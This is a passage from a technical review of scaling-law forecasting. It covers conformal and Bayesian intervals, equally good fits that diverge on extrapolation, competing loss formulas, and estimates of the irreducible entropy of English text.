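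If the new run is just like the n calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. With 19 calibration runs, the chance that it is among the 18 smallest is 18 in 20, or 90%. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or the curve is wrong, although a bad curve produces large calibration errors and so a wide interval. With fewer than nine calibration runs, a 90% interval is infinitely wide.

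Requiring the new run to be just like the calibration runs is a strong condition. Statisticians call it exchangeability, and it means that shuffling all the runs, including the new one, leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. A run of 10^31 FLOP is not exchangeable with runs of 10^20 FLOP. Its scale alone identifies it, and if the fitted curve drifts away from the truth, its error will tend to be the largest.

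Bukkapatnam and Karuturi state that their guarantee needs no assumptions about the distribution of the data, which is true of the distribution's shape, but the standard proof still requires exchangeability. Their 89.7% result suggests that percentage errors in the simulation stayed about the same size beyond the calibration range, but nobody knows whether real errors would do so over ten orders of magnitude.

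Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much coverage the method can lose. Their bound is

lost coverage ≤ Σ w_i·d_i / (1 + Σ w_i).

Here w_i is a weight between 0 and 1 on calibration run i, and d_i, also between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution of the errors changes when the new run swaps places with run i. In the ordinary method every weight is 1. If the new run is completely distinguishable from all 19 calibration runs, every d_i is 1 and the bound is 19/20, so the method could lose all of its 90% coverage. The loss was less severe with data on Australian electricity use, but coverage still fell far below 90% over a long stretch as conditions drifted.

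Barber and colleagues' remedy is to give less weight to the runs that least resemble the new one. This works well for gradual drift, when recent observations are still a good guide, but in a very long extrapolation even the largest calibration run differs too much from the target. Lowering all the weights makes the bound small, but once they total less than nine, a 90% interval again becomes infinite. An older remedy weights each calibration run by how much more common its inputs are in the new setting than in the old. It also fails here, because the ladder contains no runs near the target scale.

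Even where the coverage guarantee holds, it holds only on average across cases. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) notes that coverage can be higher than guaranteed for easy inputs and much lower for hard ones. In a scaling ladder, the hard input is usually the large run that a team is about to fund.

Bryant and Liu's version is better suited to scaling laws because it calibrates on extrapolation errors. They sort the runs by compute, fit the curve to the lowest 40% and predict the rest. Then they move the cut up by 5% and repeat until it passes 85%. They build the interval from the collected errors. This is a sensible way to forecast the next step up in compute, but it still assumes that the next step will resemble the earlier ones. Runs that span three orders of magnitude can't be used to test extrapolation across ten. Bryant and Liu's own "far extrapolation"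 test used seven runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest fitted run, which is less than one order of magnitude.

### Bayesian intervals

Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution over possible curves, called a prior, and update it with the measured runs. They forecast a distribution of losses instead of a single value. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, used a Gaussian process, a standard prior over smooth curves, to predict the training curves of model sizes they had left out. Repeating the prediction gave them a range of scaling laws. But each law was a straight line with no floor, fitted between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, so the range reflects uncertainty about missing curves within those two orders of magnitude.

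Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, allowed for many more curve shapes. They used a prior-data fitted network, which is a transformer trained on artificial examples. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves and trained the network to predict the rest of each curve from its first part. Some curves fell smoothly, some changed slope up to three times, and some fell, rose and fell again. Given the first points of a real curve, the trained network produces a probability distribution for the later points in a single pass.

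They compared it with conventional curve fits and other Bayesian methods on real curves. The first two numeric columns give the typical error in the log of the predicted value, and the last two give a calibration score, the mean squared gap between stated and observed probabilities. Lower is better for both.

| Curves | Error, fitted network | Error, best alternative | Calibration, fitted network | Calibration, best alternative |
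|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| Language tasks and small language models | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.124 |
| Published language models | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.062 | 0.099 |
| Curves that fall, rise and fall again | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.083 | 0.150 |

The network was the most accurate in every group and the best calibrated in all but one. Its calibration was still poor, as a score of 0.115 corresponds to a typical gap of 34 percentage points between stated and observed probabilities. The score may overstate the miscalibration because errors on the same curve tend to occur together. Hu and colleagues achieved better calibration with a network that predicts task scores, with 77.6% of outcomes falling inside a range meant to hold 80%.

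The prior is the larger difficulty. Lee and colleagues adjusted it by hand until the artificial curves looked like real ones from various fields, so the prior's success on curves of familiar shapes is not very surprising. Adding curves with rising sections to the prior cut the error on the fall-rise-fall group from 0.051 to 0.033, but raised it on the language group from 0.015 to 0.019.

Because of a choice in the prior, the network predicts no later change of slope if a curve is falling smoothly when the observations end. This matters especially for long forecasts. Lee and colleagues made the choice deliberately, reasoning that almost anything could happen after an unexpected break and that allowing for one would make the forecasts too uncertain. The language-model loss curve is falling smoothly where the data end, so the network's interval would not allow for a later break.

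## Different curves that fit the same data equally well

The intervals for a straight line assumed that the floor E was known. In practice, a fit has to estimate the floor along with the other constants, and very different sets of constants can fit the same runs equally well. Over two or three orders of magnitude, a curve with a high floor and a steep exponent can look almost the same as one with a low floor and a shallow exponent, but beyond the largest run the first levels off while the second keeps falling.

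Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In *Ambiguous Fits* (October 2026), Bruno Mlodozeniec and Spencer Frei measured the effect in scaling laws.

### Ten runs, two forecasts

One study generated synthetic data for ten runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, with 2% noise in the losses. It fitted the three-constant law L = E + A·C^(−α) to this data twice, starting the optimiser from a different place each time. The average Huber penalty, or fitting loss, of the two curves differed by less than 0.12%. But at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 300 times the largest run, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

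Mlodozeniec and Frei found that forecasts at 3 × 10^23 FLOP ranged from 0.120 to 0.239 among all curves whose fitting loss was within 1% of the lowest. This cut-off is strict, because with ten runs and three constants, an ordinary 95% confidence region would include curves with up to 2.9 times the smallest squared error. The range of statistically acceptable forecasts is therefore even wider.

The example was designed to be ambiguous. The true curve has no floor, and its exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 at 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. The fitted law allows only one exponent, so the slowdown gets fitted as an approach to a floor. The true loss at 3 × 10^23 FLOP is 0.045, far below the whole range of predictions. Even a list of every good fit of a formula can therefore miss the true loss if the formula is wrong.

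### How to search every fit

An ordinary optimiser returns one curve and doesn't show how many others would fit the data equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound, an old optimisation method that can rule out whole regions of parameter values at once.

The method first rewrites the law so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss of every run. It keeps E and replaces the other constants with the size of the power-law term at the smallest run and r = e^(−α), which is larger when the curve is shallower. A "box" is a range for each constant. Setting every constant to the bottom of its range gives the lowest loss that any curve in the box can predict for a run, and setting every constant to the top gives the highest.

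If E lies between 1.5 and 1.7, the power-law term at the smallest run between 1.0 and 1.2, and α between 0.2 and 0.3, the curves predict losses between 1.75 and 2.18 for a run with 100 times the compute of the smallest. If the measured loss for that run was 2.30, all of these predictions are at least 5% too low.

Summing the penalties for these unavoidable misses over all runs gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box. If the bound is higher than the loss of the best curve found so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half along its widest side and repeats the calculation on each half. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best curve's loss by more than a chosen tolerance.

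A second search finds the highest forecast among near-best curves at a target scale. It starts with the boxes that could give the highest forecasts, discards those that cannot contain a near-best curve, and keeps splitting the rest until the box with the highest possible forecast contains only near-best curves. A matching search finds the lowest forecast. For the three-constant law, each search took at most 45 seconds. The guarantee covers only the range of constants chosen at the start, and the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of constants.

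### Four real ladders

The real data came from Chinchilla, Llama 3, Delphi and a set of Apple models, with 81 to 149 runs in each ladder. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the five-constant Chinchilla law to each ladder in the standard way, from 3,125 starting points. They then searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well but gave the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest run's compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the two extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. The 95% interval for the seven-run ladder with a known floor spanned only a factor of about four, even though that forecast extrapolated slightly further.

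Some of this disagreement comes from poor optimisation. If the standard fit stops short of the minimum, more of the alternative curves will fit the data at least as well. Branch and bound showed that the standard fits had fitting losses between 2% and 180% above the smallest possible. Adding starting points usually narrowed the range of forecasts. On the Llama 3 ladder, however, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

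The rest is ambiguity in the data, which no optimiser can remove. For ladders of this size, a 95% confidence region would include curves with squared errors up to roughly 8% to 15% above the minimum. These fits used a Huber loss instead of squared error, so those figures are only a guide. By that guide, a curve 2% above the minimum fits as well as the best one, but a curve 180% above it is a bad fit. Even on the ladder where the standard fit was within 2% of the minimum, the forecasts differed at least 14-fold, so almost all of that gap must come from ambiguity in the data.

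The figures of 14 and 146 come from a local search, because certifying the range of forecasts for a five-constant law would have exceeded the compute budget. The search may have missed more extreme curves, in which case the true gaps are larger. The analysis also leaves out seed noise, which moves the data points and so changes the set of near-best curves.

An ambiguous ladder can still produce a good forecast. Delphi's own forecast, made from the same runs, succeeded at 300 times the fitted compute.

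### The trade between floor and exponent

Other recent fits show that the ambiguity arises because the fitted exponent depends on the assumed floor. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent fitted to one set of runs rose from about 0.05 to about 0.08 as the upper limit on the floor increased. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, found that lowering the assumed floor lowered every fitted exponent. It treats the floor as a structural assumption because runs of finite size do not determine its value.

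Sometimes the data rule out a floor of zero. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted six of the Pythia models with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two, but it also made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. Choosing between two positive floors is much harder, and Zhao and Ren note that uncertainty in the floor is coupled to uncertainty in both the height and the slope of the curve.

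### Rival formulas

So far every curve for a given ladder has come from the same formula. Researchers have also proposed other formulas, and each behaves differently far from the data.

The standard Chinchilla law is additive, so its penalties for limited parameters and limited data do not affect each other. Doubling the model's size therefore lowers the loss by the same number of nats whether the model trains on a billion tokens or a trillion. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier used a coupled formula,

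L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D),

in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much data it has. N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and the formula has no floor.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, combined the two. Their law, published by Meta in August, is

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

The coupled law reduces to the Chinchilla law when k = 1, and when k is below 1, extra data makes extra parameters more valuable. To test for this interaction, one can estimate directly from training runs how the benefit of more parameters changes with the amount of data. Under any additive law, this change is exactly zero. On Farseer, a public set of 404 training runs, the estimated change was non-zero throughout the grid and mostly had the sign that the coupled law requires.

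They then compared the laws on runs left out of the fit. In the main test, they split the Farseer runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter and held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute. They also used the recovered Chinchilla runs and SK-Grid, their own set of 134 runs.

| Held-out runs | Average error, additive law | Average error, Skaling |
|---|---|---|
| 112 most expensive Farseer runs | 2.34% | 0.60% |
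| Seven larger Farseer runs, beyond the grid | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| Three larger SK-Grid runs, beyond the grid | 5.17% | 0.70% |
| Chinchilla data, largest models | 1.16% | 1.28% |
| Chinchilla data, longest training | 0.63% | 0.51% |

In the main test, Skaling's error is 3.9 times smaller than the other law's. Beyond the grid, its advantage is large on SK-Grid but very small on Farseer. On the Chinchilla runs, the two laws perform about equally well, and the fitted k is 0.77, which is closer to the additive case than the 0.31 fitted on SK-Grid.

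Bryant and Liu started from a different problem. Their law, from May 2026, is for training that repeats scarce data, so it separates D, the number of unique tokens, from T, the total number of tokens seen:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability, and it keeps the predicted loss from rising without limit. The last term in h represents overfitting, which grows with model size and shrinks as the amount of unique data increases. Bryant and Liu compared the law with five others on nine sets of runs, holding out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data. The law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. For the most expensive Chinchilla runs, its typical error was 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for the additive law.

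### The same formulas at 10^31 FLOP

The published constants are enough to calculate what these laws predict far beyond the range where they were tested. The table gives the predicted loss in nats at 20 tokens per parameter, without repeated data. Losses can be compared within the two SK-Grid columns and within the two Chinchilla columns, since each pair describes the same training set-up, but not between the pairs, because the text and tokenizers differ. The additive law for Chinchilla uses the constants from the refit.

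| Training compute | SK-Grid, additive | SK-Grid, Skaling | Chinchilla, additive | Chinchilla, Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.18 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.96 | 1.73 | 1.96 | 1.87 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.67 |
| 10^31 FLOP | 1.77 | 1.26 | 1.83 | 1.55 |
| No limit | 1.75 | 1.14 | 1.82 | 1.46 |

The SK-Grid runs end at about 10^21 FLOP and the Chinchilla runs at about 10^22. Within those ranges, the rival laws nearly coincide. At 10^31 FLOP, they differ by 0.51 nats for SK-Grid and 0.27 nats for Chinchilla.

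The laws disagree far more about the compute needed to reach a given loss. On SK-Grid, the additive law needs about 6 × 10^27 FLOP to reach a loss of 1.8 nats, and Skaling needs about 4 × 10^23, a difference of four orders of magnitude. Under the additive law, no amount of scale reaches a loss of 1.7, while Skaling reaches it soon after 10^24 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor, so it eventually falls below any target loss.

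Videau and colleagues explain that their floor is so much lower because, when k is below 1, the part of the loss that scale can remove shrinks more slowly, so the formula can fit a flattening curve without a high floor. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is permanent. On the Farseer runs, the fitted floor was nearly zero, but they warn against taking this as evidence that the loss would vanish.

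Bryant and Liu's forecast has a similar weakness. The Chinchilla models trained on each token roughly once, so T and D are roughly equal and the overfitting term is hard to tell apart from the others. In the fit, it became a second power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of only 0.18. It makes up 64% of h at the centre of the data and about 97% at 10^31 FLOP, where the faster-falling terms have become small. Bryant and Liu argue that large models can memorise even text they see once, so the term may describe a real effect, but they acknowledge that data of this kind barely constrain it. Their 95% interval for the floor runs from 0.42 to 1.88 nats, which includes the additive law's 1.82.

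The table's figures are approximate because the published constants are rounded and, for SK-Grid, averaged over five fits. Bryant and Liu kept the five outliers that the refit dropped, but restoring them to the additive fit would widen the gap.

### What a better held-out score is worth

Held-out runs test a scaling law much better than a close fit does. Both SK-Grid laws explained more than 99% of the variation in loss among runs inside the range, but at 10^22 FLOP the additive law missed by 5% and Skaling by less than 1%. This is a good reason to use Skaling instead of the additive law for this set-up, including for the next model in the series. Skaling has only one more constant than the additive law, so its advantage is unlikely to come from flexibility alone.

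The case is much weaker for a forecast ten orders of magnitude away. The 10^22 runs can't distinguish between two laws that both predict them to within 1%, however far apart the laws' predictions are at 10^31. The SK-Grid runs count against the additive law with a floor of 1.75, but they provide little evidence for choosing between Skaling with a floor of 1.14 and another formula that bends slightly differently and levels off at 1.4.

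The tests also extrapolate only a short distance. The three SK-Grid runs used about ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid, and the seven Farseer runs extrapolated less far. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) introduced another formula in October and reported lower held-out errors than Bryant and Liu's. Its extrapolation test reached twice the highest compute used in its main sweep. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also ranks its formula against others by held-out error. The best-scoring law has changed several times in one year, which is normal for an active field but a problem for anyone who needs the current best law to hold over ten orders of magnitude.

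Rankings can even change with the fitting method. The Farseer team proposed a law with nine constants, which Bryant and Liu found much better than the additive law on the seven larger Farseer runs. Videau and colleagues found the two laws about equally bad on the same runs, with errors of 2.43% and 2.46%. They had left more of the large runs out of the fit, and they reported that the nine-constant law was hard to optimise. Oddly, their own law, Skaling, did better when they fitted it to a set of runs that used about a tenth of the compute, and its error on the seven larger runs fell from 2.31% to 1.51%. With so few test runs, chance accounts for part of each score.

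The most relevant comparison for a long forecast may be with the simplest law, a single curve in compute. Videau and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor separately at each ratio of tokens to parameters. For ratios between 10 and 40, it predicted the expensive runs with an average error of 0.77%, slightly better than Skaling's 0.88%. Skaling's advantage came mainly from unbalanced runs, which had far too much or too little data for the model's size.

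The choice of formula also affects the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the additive law fitted to Farseer gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while Skaling gives 20 to 40. On SK-Grid, Skaling's recommended ratio rises with compute instead of falling, so the direction of the trend depends on the training set-up.

At 10^24 FLOP, the two SK-Grid laws' predictions already differ by 0.22 nats, many times the usual variation between random seeds, so one run at that scale with the same data and training recipe would be enough to choose between them. Choosing between formulas whose predictions first diverge at 10^27 FLOP would take a run about as large as any yet trained.

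## Estimates of the irreducible loss

The original Chinchilla fit levels off at 1.69 nats per token and the refit at 1.82. Researchers use E for both the limit of a fitted curve and the entropy of text, but these are equal only under demanding conditions, so even the better fit may not measure the randomness of the text.

### Two meanings of E

E is the loss that the fitted formula approaches as N and D grow without limit, and its estimate changes when the other fitted constants change.

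The other meaning comes from information theory. Suppose that text follows some probability distribution, in which token y comes after context x with probability p(y|x), and that a model assigns it the probability q(y|x). The average loss in that context is

−Σ p·ln q = −Σ p·ln p + Σ p·ln(p/q),

where each sum runs over the possible next tokens. The first term on the right is the entropy, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if q matches p exactly and positive otherwise. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, average both terms over contexts and call the first the irreducible loss and the second the reducible loss. If "yes" follows a certain question 70% of the time and "no" 30%, the entropy is 0.611 nats. A model that gives each answer a probability of one half has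 a loss of 0.693, so training can remove 0.082 nats there and no more.

*Fast and Simplex* (2025) gives the usual link between the two meanings, which is that a model's loss should approach the entropy of its text as parameters and data grow without limit. The fitted E equals that entropy only if training drives the KL divergence to zero in that limit and the formula describes the loss all the way there. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* includes an example that meets both conditions, in which the text is a random walk and the learner counts how often each symbol follows each other symbol. The learner's expected loss is E + B/D plus much smaller terms, and E is exactly the entropy of the walk. We can't check this for natural language because nobody knows the true distribution p.

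A fitted limit can also lie well above the entropy because of how a study is designed. Some studies enlarge the model while keeping the amount of data fixed, so their loss curves level off at a value that includes the penalty for limited data. Under the Chinchilla refit, the loss of models trained on 20 billion tokens approaches 2.17 nats as model size increases, and 0.36 nats of that is the data penalty.

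Text may not have a true distribution. Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, argues that entropy is a property of a distribution, not of a text, and that it seems impossible to identify the correct distribution for natural language. In practice, researchers define the distribution by choosing a corpus, so web pages and poetry have separate entropies.

### What a fitted floor applies to

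The tokenizer, training data and context length can all change the fitted floor. Loss is averaged per token, so a tokenizer that puts 10% more text into each token raises the entropy per token by about 10%. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) fits a separate floor for each pair of training data and test set. Context length matters because a model cannot use text outside its context window. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor into a part that more context can remove and a part that remains regardless of context or scale.

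*Fast and Simplex* reports that recent studies found most changes to models and optimisers shift E and leave the exponent alone. The entropy of text cannot depend on the architecture of the model trained on it, so if those fits are right, the E they estimate is not that entropy. The fits may also be wrong, since a lower E is hard to tell from a smaller A over a short range.

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* assumes the same irreducible loss for two architectures because they share their data and prediction task. Each fitted exponent depends on that value, but raising or lowering it by 10% left the difference between the two exponents at 0.077 to 0.078. A comparison of architectures can therefore be reliable even when the irreducible loss is poorly known, but a long-range forecast of loss cannot.

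Defenders of the fitted E can argue that even if it isn't the entropy of text, it bounds the loss that models of that kind can reach. A developer scaling up a fixed recipe needs that bound. This argument is good for the next model in a series but much weaker over ten orders of magnitude, because no developer would keep the same tokenizer, context length and architecture over that range.

The bound also depends on the accuracy of the extrapolation behind it. In one comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used an earlier estimate of 0.437 nats per byte as the limit for C4, a collection of web text from 2019. Two models released later, DeepSeek-V3-Base and GLM-4.5-Base, have losses of 0.430 and 0.417 on C4, both below the estimated limit. Their training data may have included some of the C4 text, which would lower their loss without any improvement in prediction.

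### Estimates in a common unit

Older studies report bits per character, and most scaling laws report nats per token. One nat is 1.443 bits, so

bits per character = nats per token / (0.693 × characters per token).

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, report an average of four to five characters per token for the models and texts they studied. Using that average for Chinchilla converts each per-token floor into a range of values per character. In plain English text, nearly every character is one byte, so bits per byte and bits per character are almost the same.

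The first estimates came from experiments in which Claude Shannon showed people part of a text and asked them to guess the next character. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (Guerrero, 2009) lists his result, 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter for passages 100 letters long, beside several later ones. Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter, which gives tighter bounds because the size of a bet shows how confident the person is. Others used data compression, since the length of a compressed file is an upper limit on the information in it. Guerrero's own figure of 1.58 deserves little weight. He counted blocks of characters in 21 literary texts, which were too short to contain most long blocks more than once. As a result, the computed entropy of the next character became negative beyond about ten characters, which is impossible for a true entropy.

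Schürmann and Grassberger, in *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences*, extrapolated from compression in much the same way as a scaling law extrapolates from training runs. Their estimate fell slowly as the program read more text, and they fitted

h_N = h + c·log N / N^γ,

where N is here the number of characters read and h is the floor. For one text of about 769,000 characters, the measured value was 2.46 bits and the extrapolated one 1.5.

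A later study, *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018), estimated that the best language models of the time were at least 0.89 bits per word above the limit on a standard corpus. Those models scored about 4.55 bits per word, so by this estimate the limit is at most 3.66. At 5.3 characters per word, the average in Guerrero's texts, that is about 0.7 bits per character.

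The newest estimates come from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. For models that read at most 512 bytes of context, they extrapolated jointly from the losses of publicly released models and estimated a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte. Under the same conditions, the best model, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638. They estimated a second floor for web text from August 2026, with contexts of up to 1,024 tokens.

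| Estimate | How obtained | Bits per character or byte |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | people guessing the next letter, 100-letter passages | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King | people betting on the next letter | 1.25 to 1.35 |
| Teahan and Cleary | data compression | 1.46 |
| Kontoyiannis | matching repeated strings in a million characters by one author | 1.77 |
| Shakespeare's works | compression, extrapolated to infinite length | 1.7 |
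| LOB corpus (newspapers and other prose) | compression, extrapolated to infinite length | 1.25 |
| Word-level limit, 2018 | statistical estimator, converted from bits per word | at most about 0.7 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | limit of the fit, 1.69 nats per token | 0.49 to 0.61 |
| Chinchilla, refit | limit of the fit, 1.82 nats per token | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Working floor, 2026 | joint extrapolation, 512 bytes of context | 0.593 |
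| Kimi-K2-Base | loss achieved under the same conditions | 0.638 |
| Recent web text, 2026 | joint fit to five model families | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.51) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | loss achieved on the same recent text | 0.48 |

Both Chinchilla estimates of the irreducible loss are near 1.7 nats per token, about the loss at which Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws begin to contradict each other. These similar values don't establish agreement, because the losses were measured on different texts and the uncertainty in characters per token is larger than the difference between the two Chinchilla estimates.

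Estimates from people and compression programs are mostly two to three times higher than those from language models. Differences in the alphabet explain little of this gap. Many early studies dropped capitals and punctuation, but in Schürmann and Grassberger's data that lowered the estimate for blocks of six characters only from 1.86 to 1.78 bits. Prior knowledge probably explains much more, because a compression program that starts from nothing has to learn English from the file it compresses, whereas a language model has already learned it from trillions of tokens.

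Schürmann and Grassberger's formula fitted their measurements very well. It also recovered the known entropies of several chaotic systems, in one case giving 0.404 against a true value of 0.405. For ordinary English prose it gave 1.25 bits, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base now achieves 0.48 bits on prose it is unlikely to have seen. The texts differ, but the gap is so large that the extrapolated estimate was probably far too high. Schürmann and Grassberger had warned that structure across paragraphs and chapters might lower the entropy further in ways their computers could not detect.

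### Why training runs cannot fix the floor

The two sets of Chinchilla constants show how little the measured runs constrain E. The table gives the loss, in nats per token, predicted by the unrounded original constants and by those of Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Model size and training data | Original constants | Refit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.531 | 2.530 | under 0.001 |
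| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 |
| 2.9 trillion parameters, 58 trillion tokens (10^27 FLOP) | 1.767 | 1.859 | 0.092 |
| No limit | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.124 |

At a billion parameters, the original constants and the refit both predict a loss of 2.53 nats. The original constants divide it into a floor of 1.69 and a reducible loss of 0.84, while the refit divides it into 1.82 and 0.71. As scale increases, the reducible loss shrinks and the difference between the predictions approaches the 0.124 nats between the floors. At 20 tokens per parameter, reaching a loss of 1.75 nats would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP under the original constants. Under the refit, no amount of compute would reach it, because it is below the floor.

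The exponent has to change along with the floor. For a curve of the form L = E + K·C^(−α), the slope of the loss against ln C is

dL/d(ln C) = −α·(L − E).

Training runs measure L and, less precisely, its slope. Assuming a higher E makes L − E smaller, so α has to rise to keep the slope the same. With the original floor, the slope is the reducible loss of 0.84 times the compute exponent of 0.155, or 0.130. With the refit's floor, the reducible loss is 0.71, so the same slope requires an exponent of 0.130/0.71, or about 0.18. The refit's actual exponent is 0.178, so the change in the floor accounts for almost all of the change in the exponent.

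Two curves matched in this way have the same height and slope at one point and differ only in how fast they bend. They are 0.007 nats apart one order of magnitude above that point and 0.012 apart one order below it. These gaps are comparable to the noise from random seeds. To tell the curves apart, researchers need either many runs or a much wider measured range, and a wider range increases the risk that the true curve changes slope within it. Ten orders of magnitude above the matching point, the curves are 0.11 nats apart.

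Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the same trade-off in their small models, which read text one byte at a time. Raising the assumed floor from 0.593 to 0.638 bits per byte increased the model-size exponent from 0.187 to 0.199. In a related fit to 78 combinations of model size and data, the same change in the floor raised the typical error only from 0.0193 to 0.0200 bits per byte. Fitting the floor too gave the lowest error, 0.0191, but slightly worse predictions for model sizes left out of the fit than fixing the floor at 0.593.

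On recent web text, they fitted one common floor to 28 sets of models from five families. The best value was 0.317 nats per byte. They then tried other floors, refitted the remaining constants each time, and kept every floor whose squared error was at most 26% above the minimum. These floors ranged from 0.260 to 0.352, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already achieved a loss of 0.334, so they cut the range off there. They called it a sensitivity range because the assumptions behind a true confidence interval did not hold.

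A model's measured loss is the firmest evidence about the irreducible loss because it gives an upper bound without extrapolation. The KL divergence cannot be negative, so the entropy of the test text is at most the loss of any model that has not seen that text, apart from sampling error. Training runs do not give a lower bound. At 4.7 bytes per token, which is typical for these tests, the range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte for the irreducible loss means that further scaling could reduce DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss by between 0 and 0.35 nats per token.

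A fit can even produce a large floor where there is none. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) fitted a standard formula with a floor to curves whose true floor was zero, and the fitted floor's share ranged from 0.01 to 0.98 depending on the shape of the curve. The paper concludes that a fitted irreducible error does not measure the actual irreducible error.

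### Hilberg's conjecture

All of these estimates assume that the entropy of text settles at a positive value as the reader sees more context. In 1990, the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg questioned this assumption. He replotted Shannon's results on logarithmic axes, saw that about a dozen points lay near a straight line, and proposed that the total entropy of a passage of n characters grows roughly as √n.

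If the total grows as c·√n, the uncertainty about the next character is its rate of increase, c/(2√n), which falls tenfold between 100 and 10,000 characters of context. The entropy rate, the uncertainty per character that remains with unlimited context, would then be zero, so someone who had read enough could predict the next character with near certainty. Dębowski found this unrealistic in 2011, though he added that "we may be wrong".

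The relaxed version of the conjecture adds a constant rate h, so that

H(n) = h·n + c·n^β,

with β between 0 and 1. The uncertainty about the next character is then about h + cβ·n^(β−1), which again has the form of a floor plus a power law. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that researchers now consider the original conjecture too strong and that the modern version keeps h positive.

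Language models have extended Shannon's experiment to contexts a hundred times longer. Scheibner and colleagues measured how well four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters predicted English as they saw more of the preceding text. On C4, the loss was still falling at 10,000 characters. Wikipedia articles behaved similarly, but poetry seemed to level off. The absence of a plateau on C4 and Wikipedia is consistent with an entropy rate of zero, although the loss fell much more slowly than the data at short contexts would suggest. The models may also have used distant text poorly. During one model's training, predictions from short contexts soon stopped improving, while those from long contexts continued to improve slowly.

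These measurements do not show where the decline ends. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge so slowly that the observed trend could result from limited text length. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) puts the noise in Scheibner and colleagues' data at about 0.02 bits per character for long contexts. At 4.7 characters per token, that is 0.065 nats per token, or about 40% of the reducible loss remaining at Chinchilla's size under the refit.

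Knowing β would not determine h either. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* defines the law without assuming any particular entropy rate, and Dębowski (2023), in *Multiperiodic Processes*, describes two artificial sources that follow it, one with positive h and one with zero h. In the first, each token pairs a random item with a fixed fact about it. A reader gradually learns the facts but can never predict which item comes next, so h stays positive. In the second, the sequence is deterministic except for a hidden starting position for each symbol. Each new symbol reveals its position, and new symbols become ever rarer, so h is zero.

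Dębowski also doubts the evidence that the entropy rate h is zero for real language. Hilberg had only Shannon's estimates for passages of up to 100 letters. Kaplan and colleagues' results seem to suggest that h is zero, but Dębowski warns that fits of a power law plus a constant can be numerically unstable.

Hilberg's conjecture matters for a scaling law mainly because of the context window. A model that can read only W characters back cannot do better than about h + cβ·W^(β−1), however large it is. That limit is positive even if h is zero, so the conjecture does not support a forecast in which a model with a fixed window approaches zero loss. A longer window lowers the limit. If β is one half, a window ten times longer removes 68% of the gap between the limit and h. The standard formula has no term for context length, so a forecast that extends it by ten orders of magnitude keeps the floor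 of the original window even if later models read far more text at once.

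## Bends and breaks in measured curves

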